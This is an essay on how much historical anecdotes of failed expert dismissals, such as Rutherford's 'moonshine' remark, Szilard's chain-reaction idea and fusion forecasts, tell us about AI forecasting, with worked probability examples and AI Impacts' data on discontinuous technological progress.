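# How much do breakthrough anecdotes like Rutherford and Szilard tell us about AI forecasting?

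## The Rutherford–Szilard story and the claims built on it

Specialists disagree widely about when AI will reach particular abilities, and one recurring question is how much weight to give an expert's confident statement that a technology is impossible or decades away. Writers who distrust such statements often cite a few episodes from the history of technology, above all one from nuclear physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, called the hope of obtaining power from atoms "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany for London that year, read about the remark and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction, on which reactors and atomic bombs depend. Writers usually add two shorter stories. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and in 1901 Wilbur Wright predicted that nobody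 would fly for fifty years.

In a nuclear chain reaction, a neutron (an uncharged particle from the atomic nucleus) splits a nucleus, which releases energy and two or more new neutrons. Those neutrons split more nuclei, so the number of reactions can double at each step without more energy from outside. The doubling is essential because splitting one nucleus releases so little energy. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2022) says the reaction must be scaled up by more than twenty orders of magnitude. A factor of 10^20 takes about 67 doublings.

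### Rutherford's address at Leicester

Rutherford spoke on 11 September 1933 in Leicester, at the annual meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The Times summarised the address the next morning, and Richard Rhodes reprints the passage in the first chapter of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986). Rutherford asked what the prospects were 20 or 30 years ahead. He thought physicists might transform atoms with 30,000 or 70,000 volts rather than millions, and would ultimately manage it with every element. He said a single collision might release much more energy than the incoming proton had carried, but on average there would be no gain. He called this "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and said anyone who looked to it for power was talking moonshine.

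The arithmetic behind this was sound. Experimenters of the time fired beams of protons at a target. Protons and nuclei both carry positive charge and repel each other, so very few protons set off a reaction. The method could produce power only if the average energy released per proton fired was greater than the energy spent on each proton. A single reaction released much more energy than was spent on one proton, but reactions were so rare that, as a 2025 essay in UnHerd explains, the beam consumed far more energy than they returned. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, compares the scheme to making antimatter at the CERN laboratory to fuel an engine. Europhysics News (2011) similarly defends the remark as true of a single reaction, and says that only a chain reaction changes the conclusion.

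That defence fits the wording in The Times better than it fits the rest of the record. Rutherford himself had raised the question of what might be possible two or three decades ahead, and the efficiency of a 1933 accelerator does not settle it. A. S. Eve's 1939 biography, quoted in an editorial note in Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), gives a broader version of the speech. In it, Rutherford says that physicists cannot control atomic energy to any commercially useful extent, and adds, "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so." Abroad, the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), a short cable under the heading "A theory exploded", went further still and reported that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine, which turned a judgement about efficiency into a refutation. Rutherford was right about proton beams but, if Eve's version is accurate, wrong about whether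 atomic energy was ever likely to be commercially useful.

Rutherford had given a similar verdict nineteen years earlier. H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) imagined atomic energy in industry and atomic bombs in war, and Rutherford discussed it that August with a reporter from the New Zealand Herald. In the resulting article, *Radio Activity*, he called Wells's suggestion a dream of the future, because nobody had the slightest evidence that people could alter the rate at which radioactive substances release their energy. Extreme heat and cold made no apparent difference. He took the energy itself seriously, saying that one pound of the gas that radium gives off would yield some 10,000 horsepower, and that with enough of it a machine like the heat ray in Wells's *The War of the Worlds* did not seem altogether impossible. By 1933 he had broken up light nuclei in his own laboratory,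 so his earlier reason for doubting Wells no longer held, but he had a different reason for much the same conclusion.

The historian of science John Jenkin has suggested that Rutherford's later scepticism was not sincere. In a passage quoted in *Advent calendar #23*, Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might open a way to nuclear energy and deliberately talked the prospect down to postpone a devastating weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* gives some support for the motive, reporting that Rutherford feared the release of this energy before the world's peoples had learned to live in peace. But in the 1914 interview, Rutherford reached the same negative conclusion on stated technical grounds, and he was happy to speculate about a heat ray in the first month of a European war. The interview cannot refute Jenkin's suggestion, which concerns only the later statements, but it shows that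 Rutherford evidently had doubts about Wells's bombs that did not depend on a secret policy.

If Jenkin is right, the moonshine remark was not a forecasting error. Ord mentions this possibility in a footnote to *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's survival, but argues that the moral would still hold because the public could not have trusted leading authorities' confident assertions. In *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020), a post that examines the popular stories one at a time, Michael Aird accepts this argument only when experts plausibly have something to hide.

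### Szilard's idea

Szilard told his side on tapes he recorded around 1960. He had read in the newspapers that Rutherford called the industrial use of atomic energy moonshine, and he thought about it as he walked through London. He stopped for a red light at Southampton Row. As he crossed, it occurred to him that if some element gave out two neutrons for each one it absorbed, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. Rutherford's arithmetic does not apply to such a reaction. Nuclei do not repel neutrons, and Rhodes explains that a neutron need not stop until it hits a nucleus. The reactions also produce their own projectiles, so nobody has to supply E again for each attempt.

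The date of Szilard's idea is uncertain. *The Precipice* puts it on "the very next morning", and Rhodes also sets the scene on 12 September. Szilard gave no date in the *Reminiscences*. In *A Point of View*, a 2013 BBC essay, the historian Lisa Jardine points out that he told the story in two ways. In one version the idea came at once, and in the other he fretted over the problem for weeks, which would put it in early October. She prefers October, partly because of the heavy cold that kept him from the lecture, but admits she is guessing. A writer in The New York Review of Books thinks he most likely read the summary in the issue of Nature dated 16 September. Scientific American's *Leo Szilárd, a traffic light and a slice of nuclear history* has him coming straight from the lecture, which he had in fact missed.

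The idea was also incomplete, because Szilard knew of no element that would behave as he needed. His first candidate was beryllium, which looked suitable only because physicists were using a wrong value for the mass of helium. He applied for a patent in the spring of 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He tried to raise £2,000 to test the elements one by one, but did not get it. Later he tried indium, without success. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. That month the chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium by neutrons. Szilard heard the news in January, saw at once that uranium might be his element, and cancelled the withdrawal.

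Szilard thus gave up on the chain reaction in the same month as the discovery that made it practicable. Other people's work also suggests that fission was the harder step. Ord notes that the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the chain-reaction idea independently in 1934, and that Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each arrived at it within about a week of fission becoming public. The breakthrough came a day or a few weeks after Rutherford's speech if it is dated to the traffic light, more than five years after if it is dated to fission, and nine years after if it is dated to the first working reactor, in December 1942. Szilard still showed foresight. Katja Grace checked his record for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises her study, credits him with predicting correctly both that a chain reaction was possible and that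 it could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones.

Rutherford's dismissal also helped prompt Szilard's idea. Szilard said that expert pronouncements that something cannot be done had "always irritated" him, and Ord concedes in a footnote that Rutherford's prediction was partly self-defeating. Aird finds the error less surprising for that reason, since the discovery's coming the next day was not simply a coincidence. A commenter on his post replied that the connection strengthens the story, because Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that his dismissal would spur the discovery, and that expert forecasts would be worse than useless if dismissals regularly backfired. The commenter is right that the episode illustrates unpredictability, but because the remark provoked the idea, the short time between them doesn't show how near the idea already was. Landau's case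 is better evidence on that point, and it suggests that somebody would have thought of the chain reaction within a year or so without any provocation.

### Fermi's ten percent and Wright's fifty years

The Fermi story also comes from Szilard. Early in 1939, weeks after fission was discovered, Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to urge Fermi to keep quiet about chain reactions. Rabi reported back that Fermi had said "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi then went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi said there was a remote possibility that uranium emits neutrons when it splits, and then of course one could make a chain reaction. Rabi asked what "remote possibility" meant, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi answered that ten percent is not remote when the outcome may be death. If he had pneumonia and a doctor told him he had a ten percent chance of dying from it, he would get excited.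 On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons. Less than four years after the conversation, Fermi was in charge of the first reactor.

Aird thinks the ten percent figure changes how the story should be read. Fermi may have been well calibrated, meaning that events he gave a ten percent chance happened about one time in ten, and this was one of those times. Only a larger, unbiased collection of his forecasts could show whether he was. Commenters on the post disagreed about the figure's importance. One saw no evidence that the story meant anything other than what Ord and Yudkowsky had taken it to mean, while another said that learning the figure does change one's view of the incident. A more practical objection in the discussion was that a forecast that is accurate in private but misleadingly worded helps listeners no more than a wrong one. Even if Fermi's estimate was ten percent,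 he evidently lacked most of the information he needed in 1939, which does not suggest that forecasting new technology is easy.

According to Szilard, Fermi had thought of the chain reaction himself, had talked about it at a private meeting in Washington, and soon set up his own experiment to look for the neutrons. This suggests that he had not dismissed the idea. Szilard said both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. The episode is therefore a poor example of expert dismissal, though it does show how unclear the word "remote" can be.

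The evidence for Wright's prediction is weaker. On 5 November 1908, accepting a gold medal from the Aéro Club de France, he confessed to having told his brother Orville in 1901 that "men would not fly for 50 years". They were flying two years after that remark. Aird gives several reasons why this might not be a failed forecast. Wright could have invented the remark to make the achievement more impressive, his memory could have embellished it over seven years, or he could have said it once in frustration without meaning it as an estimate. In any case, he said it privately, so it reveals little about the forecasts experts make in public. The commenter who defended the Fermi story called these points speculation, and Aird had no evidence against Wright's account.

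There is some evidence that Wright was playing to his audience. The next sentence of the speech, as reproduced in *Great Aviation Quotes*, is a joke that the shock had made him avoid all predictions ever since. Yet in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter to a fellow aviation pioneer dated 1 January of the same year, he stood by his prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. He also recalled with some satisfaction that three rivals had promised, two years earlier, to see the Wrights surpassed in France within three months. The letter does not show that he invented the 1901 remark, but it does make the speech an unreliable basis for treating that remark as a considered estimate.

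Ord and Yudkowsky also mention the many eminent scientists who supposedly declared flight impossible. Yudkowsky had linked to a list of such quotations that gave no sources, and Aird looked up the first and last. The first appeared to be genuine, but for the last he found mostly other pages that repeated it as inspiration.

### What writers on AI take from the stories

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used all of these cases in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people at all intellectual work, and Yudkowsky argued that no unmistakable signal would announce its approach. He also used the development of nuclear weapons as a separate case. Most of the world learned of them from the headlines about Hiroshima, and he wrote that anyone outside the project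 probably still felt that nuclear energy was fifty years off while Fermi's reactor was running in a Chicago squash court. Aird objects that this was a secret wartime programme, unlike most technology, and that the British, Germans and Soviets had programmes of their own. He grants that few people knew about the project, and that Harry Truman learned of the bomb only on becoming president. But the public had some warning, as Ord records a New York Times article on the possibility of large fission explosions as early as 29 April 1939.

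The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) used the Fermi exchange to make a similar point. Ord's conclusion in *The Precipice* is more guarded than his telling of the stories. He writes that confident denouncements by eminent scientists are a reason to be sceptical of a technology, "but not to bet our lives against ...", because their track record is not good enough. Because these authors used overlapping examples, Aird suspected that they had drawn on one another and that nobody had sampled the cases at random.

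Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* (2025), an online companion to their book on the dangers of superhuman AI. They conclude from Szilard's case that a person can sometimes see before everyone else that a drastic technology is possible, and from Fermi's that even a great expert's first intuitions about drastic change are a bad guide. They explicitly reject the lesson that every remote possibility deserves worry. They ask what physical argument could have justified Fermi in saying "Nuts!" Some of his defenders have answered that if nuclear chain reactions were possible, the Earth ought to have exploded already. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people can always find equally plausible arguments against things that are true. Their account differs from Szilard's on one point. They write that Fermi lost the argument over secrecy, but Szilard recalled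 that once Joliot-Curie's team had published, Fermi insisted on publishing too, and the head of the department decided in favour of it.

An essay in UnHerd uses the story to make a milder claim. Frederick Soddy, Rutherford's former collaborator, had argued that atomic energy could be released on a large scale, and a lay reader in the early 1930s could not tell which man was right. The essay compares this to today's split between Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who warn that AI could cause human extinction, and Yann LeCun, who finds the idea ridiculous. It argues that the proper response to such a split is uncertainty, and that uncertainty about a catastrophe is reason enough for fear.

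These writers rely on three claims, which need different evidence. The most modest is that expert dismissals can be wrong. One real case establishes this, and Rutherford's speech in Eve's version would be enough. When Ord appeals to a track record, he needs the stronger claim that expert dismissals are often wrong. To support it, he must also count the dismissals that turned out to be correct, including Rutherford's judgement in 1914 that Wells's bombs were out of reach at the time.

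Yudkowsky's image of the squash court suggests a different claim, that expert dismissals sound the same whether a breakthrough is near or far, so a dismissal is little help in predicting when the breakthrough will come. Rutherford's statements fit this rather well, since he called atomic power a dream 28 years before the first reactor and moonshine nine years before it. The claim could hold even if most dismissals were correct, because most breakthroughs are a long way off at most times.

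## What hand-picked cases can and cannot show

Ord's appeal to a track record depends on the base rate, which is the share of all expert dismissals that fail. A single failure is consistent with a rate of one in two or one in a thousand, and those rates call for very different reactions to the next specialist who says something is decades away. The Rutherford, Fermi and Wright stories give us at most a few failures out of a total that nobody has counted.

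### How the stories reach the reader

Cherry-picking is choosing cases because they support a point and leaving out those that don't. In *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Aird guesses that the usual list arose in one of three ways. Ord and Yudkowsky may have looked for forecasts that supported their point. They may have already known of such forecasts because they or people around them had searched earlier for similar reasons. Or they may have known many forecasts and mentioned the ones that fitted. None of this requires dishonesty, and Aird says that by "biased" he means the sample, not the authors.

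Survivorship bias is the error that comes from seeing only the cases people remember. It would distort the list even if a writer quoted every dismissal they had heard of. Rutherford's speech was one news item from a scientific meeting, and people still quote it because of what happened at Hiroshima. If uranium did not undergo fission, the remark might well have been correct, and it would interest only his biographers.

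Cherry-picking and survivorship bias need different remedies. A writer can avoid cherry-picking by fixing a rule in advance, such as taking every entry in a particular book of famous predictions, and reporting whatever it turns up. But the compilers of such a book have probably left out most of the dismissals that proved right, since these make dull reading. To avoid survivorship bias, a writer has to collect dismissals from documents of the time, such as conference proceedings, before checking how they turned out.

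Ord, Yudkowsky and Russell cite the same few failures, so their books and essays may amount to a single search. If each had searched separately and found different failures, readers could infer that there are many. Aird suggests that the repeated use of such unclear examples is weak evidence that clear ones are hard to find, but he calls this speculation and says he had not looked for clearer cases himself. The evidence is also weak because a writer who needs an illustration usually stops looking after finding a good one.

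Critics of the stories can also be selective. One commenter on Aird's post doubted that these examples were any more flawed than the average expert prediction of the twentieth century, and complained that there are too many ways to decide that a failed prediction was not "serious". Aird thought this was a good point. A critic who excuses failed predictions as private, badly worded or self-defeating has to examine the dismissals that proved correct just as strictly, or the estimated failure rate will be too low.

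### A worked example

Suppose experts have made 1,000 dismissals, and a writer searches all of them for four failures. If 1% of the dismissals fail, there should be about ten failures, and the chance of at least four is about 99%. If half fail, there should be about 500, and the writer is practically certain to find four.

The usual way to compare two hypotheses is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true. A ratio of 1 means the evidence favors neither hypothesis. Here the ratio is about 1.01, because the writer was almost sure to find four failures whichever hypothesis was true. Aird makes this argument in a footnote with more extreme hypotheses, that experts are right 99% of the time or 1% of the time, and finds the evidence almost equally likely under both.

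Suppose someone draws four dismissals at random and all four turn out to be failures. If 1% of all dismissals fail, the chance of this is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. If half fail, it is one in 16, so the result favours the higher rate by about 6 million to 1. Someone hand-picking cases could present the same four stories, and only the way of choosing them would differ.

Even cases found by searching are some evidence. If only one dismissal in 1,000 fails, the pool should contain about one failure, and the chance of finding four falls to about 2%. Four real failures would therefore be strong evidence against the idea that experts are practically never wrong. Aird similarly concludes that people should not change their minds much because of these stories unless they began by assuming that experts are almost certainly right, though he concedes that many people may assume this.

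### Small pools and uncertain readers

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Aird's post that even cherry-picked anecdotes can be useful evidence if they come from a small enough set. If there have been only 100 important technological advances, and nuclear weapons and aeroplanes are two of them, then there is at least a 2% chance that another important advance will catch almost the whole world by surprise. The figure is a minimum because other advances on the list may have been surprises too. Kokotajlo had no principled way to judge importance, but he thought nuclear weapons and aeroplanes would both make his top 100 and might even make his top 20, which would raise the minimum to 10%.

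A smaller pool changes the worked example in the same way. With 100 dismissals and a 1% failure rate, we would expect one failure, and the chance of finding at least four is about 2%. With a 50% failure rate, finding at least four is still practically certain. The likelihood ratio is now about 50, which is substantial evidence for the higher rate, even though the writer chose the cases just as selectively as before.

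Whether the pool is that small depends on what we count. There may have been only 100 important advances, but each could have attracted ten dismissals, which would bring the total back to 1,000. If we instead count technologies, and check whether leading experts dismissed each one shortly before it arrived, the number of failures shrinks too, because the Rutherford and Fermi stories and the wartime bomb programme all concern nuclear energy. That leaves only two technologies. Finding two failures among 100 technologies is not very surprising even at a 1% rate, but finding two among only 20 would again be strong evidence.

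| Evidence | Chance if 1% fail | Chance if half fail | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four random draws are all failures | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 16 | about 6 million |
| A search of 1,000 finds at least four | 99% | nearly 100% | about 1 |
| A search of 100 finds at least four | 2% | nearly 100% | about 50 |
| A search of 100 finds at least two | 26% | nearly 100% | about 4 |
| A search of 20 finds at least two | 2% | nearly 100% | about 60 |

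Every technology on Kokotajlo's list did arrive, so the list can show how often an important advance surprises people when it comes. That is useful to someone who already expects AGI and wants to know how much warning to count on. The list cannot show how often technologies that experts dismiss eventually arrive, because it leaves out the ones nobody ever built. Aird said he would have included Kokotajlo's point in the post if he had thought of it. He added that it applies to the most important technologies, whereas Ord and Yudkowsky sometimes seem to be talking about technology forecasts in general.

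Another commenter defended small samples with an example from Douglas Hubbard's book *How to Measure Anything*. Someone with no feeling for grams can't say whether a jelly baby weighs a tenth of a gram or a thousand grams, but learning the weight of just one is enough to know the order of magnitude. Similarly, the commenter said, it was very surprising to find confident claims that a technology was far off when it was days or months away, and this narrowed down which theories made sense. Aird agreed that small samples can be valuable but answered that representativeness matters more here than size, and he edited the post to make this clearer.

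A short calculation supports him. Suppose a reader considers every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, and so gives a 1% chance that the rate is below 1%. If a single dismissal drawn at random is a failure, that chance falls to 0.01%. If instead somebody searches 1,000 dismissals and reports that at least one failed, it falls only to 0.9%. A failure drawn at random, like the jelly baby from the packet, is therefore much stronger evidence about the rate than one found by searching.

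### Fusion power and other late arrivals

People who think experts are too optimistic can list their own cases, usually with fusion power near the top. Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva and predicted that energy could be obtained from controlled fusion within 20 years, according to a contemporary report reprinted in Scientific American's *50, 100 & 150 Years Ago* (2005). He clearly meant practical power, since in the passage that Gateway House quotes he went on to say that it would solve the world's energy problems forever. According to Modern Power Systems, when a journalist at the next such conference asked him how much longer it would take, he answered "Twenty minus two".

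Amasa Bishop, who directed the American fusion programme, also thought it reasonable to hope for a full-scale power-producing device "within the next decade or two", according to ITER's *When fusion was almost there*. In January 1958 British scientists announced that a machine called ZETA had probably achieved fusion. It was giving off neutrons, and John Cockcroft, who led the laboratory, said he was 90% certain that they came from fusion in the hot gas. Within months his colleagues found that electric fields in the unstable gas had instead produced the neutrons by accelerating a small number of nuclei into others, a process that could not lead to a power plant.

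Some later forecasts are harder to score. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan with several possible budgets and a different timeline for each. A demonstration power plant could run by about 1990 with the largest budget, but might never run with the smallest. Later budgets fell below even the smallest in the plan. Quoting only the 1990 date makes the plan look like a failed prediction, but that date depended on money that never came.

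On 5 December 2022, 47 years after Bhabha's deadline, the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a target and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy back. The facility was still far from being a power source, because its lasers had drawn roughly 300 megajoules from the grid. In August 2026 it remained the only machine to have released more fusion energy than it took to heat the fuel, according to *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), an article from the private company Commonwealth Fusion Systems.

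The largest public project is ITER, which 35 nations are building in France. It aims to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, but will not generate electricity. World Nuclear News' *France launches roadmap for fusion energy development* (2026) traces the delays. ITER was first due to produce a plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, in 2018. In 2016 the project's council moved this to 2025, and the current plan is for fusion between deuterium nuclei in 2035. Assembly has recently gone faster than planned, and by July 2026 engineers had installed the sixth of the reactor vessel's nine sections, almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). They added the seventh in late November and should install the last two by mid-2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026).

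Commonwealth hopes to get there sooner with a smaller machine called SPARC. In August Shankland wrote that it would start operating "in coming months". MoveTheNeedle.news' *Fusion’s 40-year heat puzzle faces a test in Massachusetts* (2026) reports that the company was still building it on 25 November. Commonwealth's chief science officer recalls that outside experts doubted the company too, but only on whether it could make the powerful magnets. A large prototype then worked in 2021.

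Helion Energy made the boldest promises and has retreated furthest from them. It had said that its prototype, Polaris, would produce more electricity than it used, as soon as 2024. It now aims only to demonstrate some electricity from fusion, saying that "net electricity" was poorly defined. *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that the company also removed from its website a prediction that its first commercial plant would start producing electricity by 2028. The plant is now due to "begin initial operations" that year, and an executive has ruled out full power before 2029 or 2030.

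AI has a well-known counterpart to Bhabha's forecast. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. By 1985, no machine had come close.

### What the optimists' mistakes leave open

Bhabha and Simon said "soon" and were wrong, which is evidence against the view that technology generally arrives earlier than experts expect. Their mistakes don't refute the claim that dismissals often fail, because that claim is about what happens after an expert says "impossible" or "decades away". Experts could easily be bad at both kinds of forecast. We also can't infer how often dismissals fail from how often promises do, because people who make promises often have a reason to exaggerate. Neuhauser notes that Helion's bold claims helped it raise $1.5 billion. Together, Bhabha's and Rutherford's mistakes give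 us more reason to distrust confident dates of either sort, which is close to Ord's own view.

The history of fusion does contain evidence in favour of dismissals. Any specialist who said in 1955 that fusion power was at least fifty years away was right. But finding such remarks would take work, because they seldom get into collections of famous predictions.

Physicists' rejection of cold fusion is directly relevant to the claim. In March 1989 two chemists at the University of Utah, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced that they had produced fusion at room temperature by passing a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode. Their evidence was heat that they could not explain chemically. Physicists objected that ordinary deuterium fusion would also produce roughly a trillion neutrons per second for each watt of heat, enough to endanger anyone near the apparatus. Fleischmann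 and Pons had reported millions of times fewer. Several leading laboratories tried to repeat the experiment and failed. At a meeting of the American Physical Society that May, speaker after speaker rejected the claim, and in November a panel for the US Department of Energy found the evidence unpersuasive. A team funded by Google tried again and reported in 2019 that it had found no sign of the effect.

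So far the physicists have been right for 37 years. But they rejected only one reported result, because a by-product was missing, whereas Rutherford's conclusion, at least in Eve's version, covered atomic energy in general. Cold fusion is also as hand-picked as the moonshine speech. It is famous because the announcement was sensational, and it proves only that dismissals can be right.

Dismissals make better evidence if they are collected before anyone knows whether they are right, provided someone later counts how many were. Two appeared in 2026, when the plasma physicists Timothée Nicolas and Karl Lackner published papers questioning Helion's approach. Nicolas calculated that a reactor like Polaris would probably not produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses, and told Neuhauser that the company's assumptions seemed "wrong by orders of magnitude". Lackner found that the fuel nuclei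 probably could not stay much hotter than the electrons around them, as the design requires. Helion replies that it can recover energy far more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and before the nuclei cool. If Helion succeeds, writers will probably quote Nicolas's remark alongside Rutherford's, but if it fails, few people outside the field are likely to remember either paper.

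## How often technology jumps ahead of its trend

An expert who says a technology is decades away is often extrapolating from the field's past pace. A sudden jump would make such a forecast wrong even if the expert had read the trend correctly, so it matters how common sudden jumps are. The research group AI Impacts studied this question from 2015 to 2020, mainly to learn whether AI is likely to make such a jump. Katja Grace, who also checked Szilard's record as a forecaster, was first author of the work, and Kokotajlo was a coauthor.

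### How AI Impacts turned jumps into years

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers began by asking for examples on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt bends. They got around ninety suggestions and had not finished with about fifty of them at the end of 2019.

For each case, the researchers looked for measures of progress with usable historical data. For Eli Whitney's cotton gin, one measure was the weight of cotton that one person could gin in a day. They ignored measures that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, because anyone who invents enough of these can find a jump in one of them.

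They then worked out how fast each measure had been improving before each new data point, usually assuming linear or exponential growth. Suppose a measure was at 600 units five years ago and rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the invention is 95 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts counts anything over ten years as a discontinuity and anything over a hundred as a large one.

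This calculation can produce large jumps from poor data. Book production in Western Europe, for example, seems to have jumped more than a century ahead of its trend four times, but the data points are 50 or 100 years apart and the trend is noisy. So a researcher also judged whether each discontinuity clearly departed from a well-established trend, and called it robust if it did.

Even in a robust case, the size of the jump depends on which curve is fitted to the earlier trend. The SS *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ship size was growing exponentially, it was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Grace notes that the size of British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

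### What they found

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends. It identifies 63 events that caused discontinuities and classifies ten of them as both large and robust.

| Event | What improved | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
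| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of mass | about 7,000 |
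| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large robust discontinuity. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of one each year, or about 3% over thirty years.

These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends they thought were likely to jump. AI Impacts calls the results a "loose upper bound" for similar trends. But the researchers studied some trends for only part of their history, so they may have missed jumps. Nine of the ten events happened after 1850, so an average that includes earlier centuries may also understate the yearly rate for a modern technology. Grace concluded that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, though still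 not very common.

The count also leaves out technological firsts. AI Impacts needed at least two earlier data points to establish a trend, so the first powered flight could not count as a jump in airspeed. Airspeed records between 1903 and 1976 contain only one discontinuity, in 1956, when a British jet put the record 19 years ahead of its trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* excludes cases where a measure rises from zero, because this happens once for every measure that starts there. That is reasonable for studying trends, but Wilbur Wright's estimate that flight was fifty years away and Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine" were both about when something would first happen.

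Discontinuities were also much more common in measures of product features, such as the size of a ship, which averaged 4.6 each, than in other measures, which averaged 0.7. Grace suspects that progress is smoother on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for every small improvement in them. Nuclear weapons are a good test of this idea because they made the biggest robust jump of modern times on one measure and perhaps none on another.

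### Nuclear weapons by weight and by price

The first measure is the relative effectiveness factor, the mass of TNT that does the same work as one unit of mass of the explosive. Gunpowder had a factor of about 0.5 in the year 800, and the best chemical explosive of the early 1940s had a factor of nearly 2. That is slightly less than two doublings in over 1,100 years, or about one every 600 years. Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb, had a factor of about 4,500. An increase from 2 to 4,500 is about 11 doublings, which would have taken about 6,600 years at the old rate.

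Grace's first estimate, in *The Biggest Technological Leaps* (2015), was "something like 6000 years". AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives about 7,000, mostly because of rounding. Leaving medieval gunpowder out of the trend still gives more than 3,000. If anything, the comparison understates the bomb's advantage, because its mass includes the casing and machinery, while the figures for chemical explosives cover only the explosive itself. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, one pound of fissioning uranium releases as much energy as 8,000 tons of TNT, or about 16 million times as much as a pound of TNT.

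Early nuclear weapons were no improvement over TNT, however, in cost per unit of explosive energy. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 dollars, each additional Nagasaki-type bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT cost about $10,500 per ton. Spreading the cost of the whole Manhattan Project over the nine bombs that existed by 1946 raises the nuclear figure to $111,000 per ton.

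The evidence for these prices is thin. The figure of about $25 million for the bomb comes from an anecdote about what the pilot told an admiral just before take-off. The price of TNT comes from a congressional hearing around the end of the First World War and covers only the explosive, so a finished conventional bomb must have cost more. AI Impacts also had no long series of prices and could not calculate a discontinuity in cost. It concludes only that a jump seems unlikely.

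A stronger objection is that energy per dollar was the wrong thing to measure. Grace partly concedes this in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (2015), saying that destruction per dollar, or the effect on the chance of winning the war, would be closer to what people wanted. A nuclear attack needed one plane, whereas small bombs with the same total explosive power needed many, and the planes and crews seem to have cost far more than the bombs. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano roughly compared the cost of killing people with nuclear weapons and with firebombing. He guessed that the two cost about the same during the war, even including the Manhattan Project's development costs. By 1950 nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper.

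A commenter on Christiano's post objected to using dollars and tons of TNT as measures, because they make a single mission look interchangeable with a whole bombing campaign, and suggested measuring the time needed to destroy each target instead. That seems closer to what changed in 1945, when one aircraft became able to destroy a city. But another commenter doubted that the slow bombers of the time could have reached a well-defended target, so this measure might not have jumped as far as explosive power did.

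The cost comparison still shows forecasters that how often technology jumps depends heavily on which measure we choose. Someone who tracked only the price of explosives would have seen nothing unusual in 1945, while someone who tracked their power per pound would have seen thousands of years of progress at once. A critic of AI Impacts complained that people can make any technology look continuous if they try enough measures and time windows. People could also make almost any technology look discontinuous this way.

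### Jumps, critical masses and surprises

People who use nuclear weapons as a precedent for AI often conflate the jump in explosive power with the sudden start of a chain reaction in a reactor and with experts' surprise.

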